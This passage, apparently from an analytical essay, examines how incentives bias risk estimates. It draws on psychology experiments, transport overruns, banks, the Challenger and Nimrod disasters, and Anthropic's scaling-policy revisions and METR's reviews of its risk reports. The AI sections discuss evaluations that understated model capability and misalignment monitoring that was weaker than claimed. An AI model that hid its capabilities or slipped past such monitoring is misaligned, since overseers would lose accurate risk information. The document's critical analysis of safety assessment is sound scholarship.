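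In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested these conditions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to defend them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know. People who knew the listener's views shifted towards those views. Those facing an unknown listener thought in a more complex way and anticipated objections if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. People who had already taken a position mostly used their thinking to defend it.

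Timing also mattered in related experiments that Kunda reports. Telling people that they would have to justify their judgment had no effect if they were told after seeing the evidence, even though they had not yet given an answer. By then they had already interpreted the evidence. Accountability can also make judgment worse. In one study Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information. A risk report contains a lot of material that is only loosely relevant to its conclusion, so an author worried about having to justify it could make the same mistake.

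An estimator at an AI company usually knows which executives will read the draft and can guess whether they want to launch. If the last report graded a risk "very low", the estimator may also feel committed to that grade. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, suggests that an audience's wishes matter outside the laboratory too. In a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led the staff to stress information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Intelligence analysts also estimate rare dangers for powerful readers. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" for them and recommends testing any particular form of it in controlled field trials before relying on it.

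### From students and auditors to AI risk teams

None of these people were estimating the risk of a catastrophe, and the best-known effect was smaller when the experiment was repeated. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, reran the 1995 lawsuit experiment on computers in a laboratory. Again, people who knew their role before reading the case settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical comparison that included the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because they could trace the lower settlement rate to how people weighed the legal arguments. That is generous, given how much smaller the effect was, and nobody should expect a lab that changes the order of its work to see an improvement as large as the early experiments suggest.

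The evidence that people judge in favour of their own side is broader, coming from several research groups and tasks and including professionals. Among the auditors, neither age nor years of experience affected the results. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a similar bias among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. However, those negotiators were not randomly assigned to a side, and Autor points out that some of their answers may have been tactical. Practising lawyers also lean towards their own clients when they predict case outcomes, but they have some choice about which clients to represent. The same problem would affect any survey of AI companies' staff. People who think a company's models are tolerably safe are more likely to take a job there, so an optimistic estimate could reflect who applied rather than how the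 job influenced them.

Experience might correct the bias if estimators saw their mistakes. Babcock and colleagues doubt that this happens even in the courts, because litigants would have to lose repeatedly and blame their own judgment instead of the judge's. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get almost no such feedback. They do have months instead of half an hour to form their estimates, and colleagues who can object. Time alone is unlikely to help much, since an earlier study that Spamann discusses found a similar bias in law students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on their case.

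Some people who estimate AI risk may instead lean towards high estimates. They may have joined a safety team because they fear a disaster, or have warned about one in public, and a finding of low risk might make their work look less important. The experiments give no reason to think these people are immune to bias. The motorcyclists leaned towards a high award just as the drivers leaned towards a low one, and some valuations in the table were too high while others were too low.

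Expecting a result can affect judgment much as wanting it can. Autor describes an experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues in which people questioned suspects about a staged theft. The researchers told some questioners that 80 percent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 percent were. The higher figure made questioners more inclined to think their suspect was guilty. Other people who listened to recordings judged 40 percent of suspects guilty when the questioner had expected guilt and 30 percent when the questioner had expected innocence, though this difference was only suggestive. If it is real, testers who expect a model to be dangerous or safe could produce evidence that also misleads a neutral reader.

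In the table, the two leanings nearly cancel out, since both midpoints fall within $0.3 million of the professors' figure. But the experimenters recruited equal numbers for each side and gave them equal weight. In a company, the people who want to launch may outrank or outnumber the people who are afraid to, or on some teams the reverse may be true. A gap between two teams' estimates also doesn't show which team is biased, because it proves only that at least one estimate is wrong, as Spamann notes.

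### When to tell the estimator about the launch

The lawsuit experiments suggest that an estimator should read the evidence and write down an estimate before learning which answer would be convenient. Warnings, reminders and payment for accuracy all come after the person has a side, and none of them removed the bias in these experiments. Anthropic's rules for internal deployment allow estimators to learn which answer would be convenient first.

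A company cannot fully blind its employees to its interests, because they know it makes money from releasing models, just as the victim of a road accident knows which side they are on. But knowing that the company wants to release models is a weaker influence than knowing that a particular model ships on Tuesday if its risk is graded "low". The company could withhold the launch date, the preferred decision and the grade that would permit it.

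The estimator needs to know how people would use the model, because the risk depends on who has access and which safeguards are running. The company could ask for estimates of several arrangements, such as internal use only, release to selected customers and release to everyone, without saying which one it prefers. It could also mix the launch candidate with older models and with versions it doesn't intend to release. A go-between could answer technical questions about safeguards, so the estimator doesn't have to sit in launch meetings. The company could allow the same number of weeks for every assessment, so that the deadline doesn't reveal the launch date.

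Estimators can be blinded and still know how much their work matters. Kunda found that people reason more carefully when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and they don't favor any particular answer. A manager could therefore tell estimators that thousands of lives may depend on their accuracy, and that they will have to explain their reasoning to a respected reviewer whose opinion they don't know. The manager should tell them this before they open the file.

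Many senior staff will know the launch plan whatever the company does. For them, the best-supported remedy is to write down, in private, reasons their estimate might be too low, or too high if they tend towards alarm. Each person looks for weaknesses in their own view, rather than leaving that to an appointed devil's advocate. The evidence is one experiment with 49 pairs of students, along with older studies in which listing counterarguments reduced overconfidence.

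A company can also check whether blinding worked by asking the estimators, after they hand in their figures, which model and arrangement they think it wants to launch. If most of them pick the right one from four equally plausible options, they probably knew the plan while they were working.

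## Forecasts fitted to decisions in companies, banks and engineering

The experiments on motivated reasoning mostly used students with small sums at stake. Transport planners, banks and space agencies make forecasts that determine whether they may go ahead with something worth millions or billions, and researchers can compare some of those forecasts with what happened. But nobody randomly assigns planners to a side, so a forecast that turns out too low may reflect bad luck, poor methods or the way someone chose between projects rather than motivated reasoning. Much of the research is an attempt to rule out these other explanations.

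### Forecasts inside a firm

Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how firms make decisions, pointed out that a department can influence a decision by slanting the information it supplies. Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961), in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*, tested similar ideas in the laboratory with cost and sales estimates.

Cyert and March added that people who expect biased information will adjust for it. If a finance director knows that the sales department always doubles its forecasts, she can halve them, and the exaggeration does no harm. This works only if she knows the size of the bias and it stays the same. A chief executive who has worked with the same risk estimators for years may know roughly what they mean by "low", but a member of the public cannot work out the correction.

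The adjustment also penalises honest forecasters. A salesperson who reports the true forecast to this director gets half the budget the work needs, and soon learns to double it like everyone else. At an AI company, a worried estimator who thinks executives discount every warning has a similar reason to overstate a risk.

A standard discount would not fix this, because organisations don't all err in the same way. In *Do Forecasts Produced By Organizations Reflect Anchoring and Adjustment?*, Bromiley (1987) examined real organisations' forecasts for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure. The biases he found did not follow one consistent pattern.

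In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained how forecasts can be too optimistic without anyone deliberately slanting them. They argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and take an "inside view", building the forecast from the plan and the steps they imagine while neglecting how similar plans turned out. Since a plan describes things going right, the forecast comes out too optimistic. The same habit can make people too cautious about taking risks, because they judge each gamble alone and forget that gains and losses average out over many of them.

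An estimator who lists a model's safeguards and imagines an attack failing at each one is taking the inside view. The outside view would start from how often developers have wrongly believed that their safeguards were running, and that record would include Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges. The point about excessive caution applies less well here, because losses average out only if the organisation survives to take the next gamble, and it wouldn't survive a large enough catastrophe.

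### What 258 transport projects cost

The best-known evidence on fitted forecasts comes from public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The projects were completed between 1927 and 1998 and were worth about $90 billion in total. The study used the estimate available when decision makers chose to build, or the closest later one, and corrected for inflation. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects and were 28 percent higher on average across all projects.

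| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |

A low estimate helps a project win approval, which brings work to engineers and builders and sometimes a federal grant to the city. The penalties for underestimating are usually trivial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that differences in this incentive may partly explain why road estimates were better than rail estimates. Most American highway money reaches the states by formula, so a highway department with a fixed budget wants to know what a road will cost, whereas a rail line more often has to win a vote. Rail and tunnels may also be technically harder to estimate, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

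Project promoters object that the comparison is unfair, because early estimates are bound to be rough and projects change. A light rail line in Los Angeles gained better crossings, pavements and fences after its approval, so the city paid more but also got a safer line. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that decision makers had only the early estimate, and that roughness alone should make some estimates too high and others too low. They add that promoters routinely leave out safety work, environmental work or geological risks that they will have to pay for later. Planners call introducing these costs one slice at a time "salami tactics". If an AI company left a poorly understood threat out of its first report and added it after launch, its risk estimate would rise in the same way.

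### Optimism, lying or selection

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that lying best explained the overruns. They argued that honest errors would scatter around zero and that forecasters would have learned from them, but the overruns showed no sign of shrinking over 70 years. They also relied on interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its forecast passenger numbers to please an elected official. Wachs had only a small sample, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't claim to have conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

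The argument that honest errors would scatter around zero overlooks selection. Suppose a city can build one of three rail lines, each of which would really cost $100 million. The estimators are honest but imprecise, so each estimate is equally likely to come out at $80 million or $120 million. The city builds whichever line looks cheapest. It will pick an $80 million estimate unless all three come out high, which gives a probability of

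$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.875$$

In this invented city, 87.5 percent of the lines that get built overrun, each by 25 percent, and the average overrun across all the lines built is about 20 percent. Nobody lied or was optimistic. The estimators wouldn't improve with experience, because their errors across all three proposals average zero, but the city should learn to distrust the cheapest bid.

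But selection can't account for the planners who told Wachs they had manipulated their figures, and it's hard to say how much of the 28 percent it explains. The size of the problem also depends on the sample. Odeck's 2004 study of 620 Norwegian road projects found overruns in only about half of them, averaging 8 percent. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl suspected their own average was, if anything, too low, because managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold their accounts.

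Bent Flyvbjerg has emphasised different causes of bad forecasts at different times. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2013) criticised them for underrating the deliberate distortion of forecasts. By 2021, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2021), he and Dirk Bester were tracing overruns to a psychological root cause, planners' persistent tendency to underestimate things like geology, schedules and complexity. The two accounts are compatible, since an organisation can reward optimists with promotion without ever needing to ask anyone to lie.

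The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Penalties might deter forecasters from lying, but for sincere optimism Flyvbjerg proposes *reference class forecasting*, which starts from the actual results of similar projects. When an option is selected because it has the best estimate, the decision maker has to adjust that estimate to be less favorable before relying on it. An AI company faces this selection problem if it develops several versions of a model, or several sets of safeguards, and launches the one with the lowest estimated risk.

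Transport planners went on underestimating costs for 70 years, even though anyone could eventually compare a railway's estimate with its final bill. A risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a single AI model cannot be checked that way.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks are the closest parallel to AI companies, because a large bank estimates its own risk and gains directly if the estimate is low. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, or *capital*, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, the basic requirement is

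$$\text{required capital} = 8\% \times \text{risk weight} \times \text{size of loan}$$

A bank must hold €8 million of capital against a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100 percent, and €4 million if the weight is 50 percent. Regulators used to set the weights. A bank with an approved model instead estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and the weight follows from that estimate. The bank can therefore free capital for more lending by lowering its estimates, without changing its loans.

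Germany phased this approach in, so for some years banks held some loans under the old fixed weights and others under their own models. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) compared the two groups of loans to find out what the models had changed. A recession would raise defaults in both groups, so it couldn't by itself explain a difference between them. In an earlier version of the study, loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than the others but defaulted more often.

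According to the 2016 working paper, the banks' internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. If 2 percent of a group of loans defaulted, for example, the bank would have predicted 1 to 1.5 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with understated risk weights, which suggests that someone in the bank knew they were riskier. Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it, which honest mistakes wouldn't easily explain.

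In a *syndicated loan*, several banks lend jointly to one company, and each estimates the chance that the company will default. Because the borrower is the same, any difference between the estimates must come from the banks. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital, which had the greatest need to reduce their capital requirements, reported lower risk for the same loans. This held even after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so a few habitually optimistic banks can't have produced the result. In the 2014 version of the paper, the difference in the estimated probability of default reached one percentage point for a bank's portfolio.

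The effect was stronger for loans that were large, risky or opaque. A bank gains more from understating the risk of a large or risky loan, and outsiders have more trouble challenging its estimate for an opaque one. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, which means they contained less information about risk than those of better-capitalised banks. There is no obvious innocent reason for a borrower to look safer to a lender that is short of capital.

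Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied trading, where a bank finds out much sooner whether its estimate was too low. A bank reports a daily loss it expects to exceed on only about 1 trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. If its losses breach that level far more often, the reported level was probably too low. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), they found that a fall in a bank's equity capital led to substantially more breaches in the following quarter. In their first draft, from 2014, they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation tripled the number of breaches.

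A turbulent market could produce that pattern without any underreporting, since it can both wipe out a bank's capital and cause unusually large losses. Begley and colleagues therefore also used a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of underreporting jumps. Market conditions should not jump at the same point, so a change in the banks' behaviour there is better evidence that the incentive caused the underreporting. The underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under strain. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) notes that this makes the banks' figures least informative when people need them most.

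None of these researchers could observe what the modellers were thinking. A bank has many defensible ways to build a model, and its staff may have believed in the one they chose. The underreporting happened even though supervisors had to approve the models. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that banks have less room for discretion when there is more distance between them and their supervisors. They also see advantages in simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which ties capital to the total size of a bank's business and so doesn't depend on a risk estimate that the bank could understate.

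The pressure on an AI company probably varies over time, as it does for banks. A company that is short of money or has just watched a rival launch a better model is in a similar position to a bank short of capital, and its estimates deserve more suspicion then. Researchers could catch the banks only because they had data on thousands of loans and defaults, and a formula for what a lower estimate was worth, but AI companies have no catastrophes to count. The syndicate comparison would be easier to copy because it needs no defaults. Several companies could estimate the risk of the same model, and a researcher could check whether the company that wants to release it gives the lowest estimate.

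### The space shuttle

Estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand within the shuttle programme. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman observed that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

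The estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart. An independent engineer consulting for NASA thought they would cause a failure in 1 or 2 flights per 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. Working closely with the hardware didn't guarantee a high estimate, since Rocketdyne's engineers were far more optimistic than Marshall's.

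NASA had data it could have used to estimate the shuttle's risk. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no people and that, because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An estimator who confuses the two is basing the risk estimate on the decision to fly.

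Feynman also described how NASA loosened its limits on engine running time. At first, it seems to have let an engine fly for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failing. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A limit in the spirit of the old rule would have been about half that time, but NASA set it at the full 1,375 seconds. Officials also argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but nobody knew whether they did.

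Officials treated earlier damage to the kind of rubber seal that caused the accident as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded some seals on previous flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, and no one understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

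Feynman wrote that when engineers couldn't work fast enough to meet the original criteria, officials altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could go ahead on time. He left open whether managers quoted a risk of 1 in 100,000 to keep government money flowing or sincerely believed it. He found no such lowering of standards in the team that checked the shuttle's onboard software. There, a separate group tried to find errors as if it were a customer, and treated each one as serious. So standards held in one department of the agency while they slipped in others that faced the same schedule.

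Before the accident, the shuttle's own record gave little evidence for choosing between the two estimates. It had flown 24 times without a loss, which had a 79 percent chance if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and was almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000. The loss of the 25th flight was much stronger evidence, because the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is 22 percent at the engineers' figure and 0.025 percent at management's. An AI company that has released a few dozen models without a catastrophe is in roughly the same position as NASA after flight 24, except that it has no record of 2,900 earlier rockets to consult.

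Management's estimate was lower than the engineers' by a factor of 1,000, whereas transport planners' estimates were off by 28 percent on average. One space agency is too little evidence for a general rule, but the difference makes sense. A planner who estimated a bridge at a thousandth of its cost would be discredited within months, while a manager could keep quoting a risk of 1 in 100,000 through years of successful flights. If wishful estimates are indeed easier to maintain for rare events, estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are about as vulnerable to wishful thinking as any.

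### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The most probable cause was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. British rules had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, and the Nimrod had one. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

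BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. According to Haddon-Cave, most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading the reports.

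Whatever started the fire on the Nimrod, the open hazards were in the documents, and anyone who had read them could have counted them before the aircraft took off. BAE Systems said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Investigators did have to cut short their work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage disappeared, but counting the open hazards doesn't require knowing the cause. This check suits AI safety cases well because it doesn't depend on a catastrophe happening. A reader can check which threats on a company's list it has addressed with evidence and which it has addressed only with an assurance.

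The Nimrod was already flying when this safety case was written, so the case wasn't needed to get a new aircraft approved. The armed forces were using the Nimrod heavily, and the ministry's logistics arm was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. A finding that the fleet was dangerous would have been extremely inconvenient, and few people looked for danger because they assumed the fleet was safe. An AI company is in a similar position when it assesses a model that its staff already use every day, as Anthropic's 30-day allowance for internal deployments permits. The company's experience with the model by then provides some real evidence, but the people writing the assessment also have a reason to expect that nothing is wrong.

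Haddon-Cave returned to the subject in a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said that military safety cases tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted, and that they argued for safety instead of asking what could make the equipment unsafe. For that reason, he had proposed renaming them "risk cases". The risk reports that AI companies publish follow the same idea, but a new name would not have fixed QinetiQ's failure to read BAE's work.

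Haddon-Cave's other main proposal was to stop outsourcing the documents. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, wrote long reports in back offices, while most of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base didn't know its safety case existed. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write risk cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. His reasoning counts against handing AI risk estimates to outsiders who barely know the model, but it doesn't support leaving them with the developer, because he wanted to take the work away from the manufacturer. An AI company is the manufacturer of its model and often one of its heaviest users.

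## What the labs' own documents show

Anthropic's assessments of its own models are fairly well documented. The company dates each change to its scaling policy and usually gives a reason. Outside reviewers have publicly criticised its risk reports, and a senior employee has described the pressure on the people making the assessments. This record is much better evidence of when things happened than of why. For example, if a company rewrites a rule a week before the end of a report's coverage period, it may have wanted a better result, or the people preparing the report may have just noticed a problem with the rule.

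### Pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its scaling policy and led the rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. That day he gave a personal account of how the old policy had affected risk assessment. At two of its thresholds, for advanced chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, the old policy called for protecting the company's models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

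Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought it would have done the public little visible good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

Employees rarely volunteer unflattering accounts of their employer, which makes Karnofsky's more believable. But he was also defending a new policy that dropped the commitment to pause, and his case for dropping it was stronger if the pressure had been severe.

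Karnofsky's description of the pressure deserves more weight than his assurance about the calls. The advisers in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also knew that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy had been distorting risk assessment daily. The policy may have taken up people's time and attention without changing any verdict, or it may have shifted many small judgments, each reasonable, as in the invented example where a risk of 1 in 1,000 became 1 in 16,000.

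### Changes to the rules, by date

One of the four revisions that matter most here concerns *ASL-3* (AI Safety Level 3), a set of filters and security controls that Anthropic first switched on in May 2025.

| Effective date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Nearby launch or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats in question don't depend much on insiders stealing a model | ASL-3 safeguards activated on May 22 |
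| April 2, 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers | Readers had found the wording unclear | Claude Mythos Preview introduced in April |
| May 26, 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat of concern better | Risk report in August |
| July 8, 2026 | No crossing if AI only keeps overall progress from slowing down | The question had come up in discussion | Coverage date of the August report, July 15 |

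With so many launches and reports, some of these dates would fall close to one by chance. Suppose a company has a launch or a major report every six weeks and revises its policy four times, on random dates. Each revision has a 1 in 6 chance of falling in the week before one of those events. The chance that at least one of the four does so is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 0.52$$

or about 52 percent. There is an innocent reason for the dates to cluster even more than that, since people read definitions most closely when they are about to apply them.

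The May 2025 revision is the most suspicious of the four, because it removed a requirement shortly before the company had to meet it. Anthropic called it a minor change to a footnote. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its changelog, Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters. It said these people would be more likely to use a trick that defeats the filters everywhere than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one.

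That is a decent argument about the threat, but Karnofsky's account adds a practical consideration. Staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant, and some thought it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Karnofsky considered that unrealistic in the time available, and thought the company probably met the lower standard already. The revision therefore settled the disagreement in favour of the standard Anthropic could meet. Both considerations may have been sincere, but the changelog mentioned only the threat.

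Suppose AI progress runs at 10 points a year on some scale and would have slowed to 5 without AI tools. The tools have doubled progress compared with what it would have been, but because the overall pace hasn't changed, this doesn't cross the threshold under Anthropic's July 2026 revision. The company's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which progress keeps accelerating, and a steady pace gives little sign of that. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

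Doubling the pace of AI development squares the yearly multiplier. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI development by 9, so fitting two such years into one multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

Both revisions of the research threshold made it harder to cross than the alternative reading would have. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, both would have gone in this direction 1 time in 4, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. It is less clear whether the May 2026 change made a threshold harder or easier to cross. The test is now whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version, so critics can argue about the change line by line.

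Other revisions added checks. On April 29, 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The July version required the company to disclose when it had redacted something, but guaranteed the full text to only at least 200 regular staff instead of all of them.

Anthropic had already relaxed a deadline after missing it. Its October 2024 revision, which ended prespecified tests, also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had been three days late, and said the short interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It was probably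 right about the three-day delay, but leaving out those techniques is more worrying because it makes a model look weaker than it is.

In March 2025, Anthropic announced that it would not keep its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that capability thresholds don't fall into neat levels. Within two months it activated ASL-3. Under the old commitment, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests by then.

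### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 estimate

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

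METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative, which can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and nine say no while one skips the question. Reporting that none of ten said yes makes the evidence look slightly stronger than reporting that none of nine did, and the person who skipped may have been the one with doubts. But even a correct count would be weak evidence. If a fifth of all employees would say yes, nine chosen at random would still all say no about 13 percent of the time.

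A single miscount in the convenient direction is weak evidence of fitting, since half of all random errors would go that way. The choice of evidence is a bigger concern, because Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions for a conclusion that mattered a great deal to the company. Staff opinion can also err in the alarming direction. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

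METR also objected to the structure of the argument, saying that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research and had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before that point.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That evidence supports the rating, but Anthropic can't have used it to choose the rating in February.

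After METR criticized the report, Anthropic planned changes to it. METR published one review of the original and another of the revised version it expected, and in the second it still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. In March, METR (2026) had also published separate reviews of two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, from February 11 and March 3. Readers can compare such reviews to see how far an outsider's objections still applied after the company's corrections, but they can't learn from them what the company changed before METR saw a version.

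### METR's reviews in the autumn

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

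Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal report, so their agreement is not an independent measurement of the risk. If their reasoning is right, the rating will also become less reliable as models improve. A "low" rating that depends on models being weak has to rise as they get stronger, unless safeguards improve enough to compensate. A company whose methods might not detect the higher risk could keep reporting "low" in good faith.

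In the November 5 review, on automated research, METR found the risk low but thought it plausible that the early warning threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had concluded in August that its models had not crossed the threshold, although it described itself as "less confident" in this assessment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly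 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 as easily as 1.97, and only 1.97 would make a reader wonder about the next model. Anthropic wrote down the less convenient version and showed it to METR, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to hide it. Still, the wording kept the public estimate on the convenient side of a limit, whether or not anyone intended that.

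An honest analyst could have concluded from METR's measurements that Anthropic's rate of improvement had either more or less than doubled. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of an index of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

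METR's factor also differs slightly from the one in the policy. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at double the pace the company would otherwise expect and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. METR compared the recent pace with that of one particular period, which may have been slow for Anthropic. If it was, progress could be twice as fast as in that period without being twice as fast as in the company's best earlier period. METR also measured the pace in October, while Anthropic's verdict concerned models from July.

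If METR is right that the models were improving faster than before, the July revision may have made no difference to the verdict. The revision excluded cases where overall AI progress stays level or slows down, which doesn't seem to describe Anthropic in 2026. Someone who saw only that the company had narrowed the threshold a week before the coverage date might easily have assumed the change decided the outcome.

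Anthropic still had some reason to prefer "not crossed", although under the current policy a crossing would no longer force it to pause regardless of what its competitors were doing. A crossing would require external review of any significantly redacted report. It would also trigger a promise to delay development if Anthropic had a clear lead and couldn't make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its companion assessment, because Anthropic redacted it.

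### Decisions that went against the company's convenience

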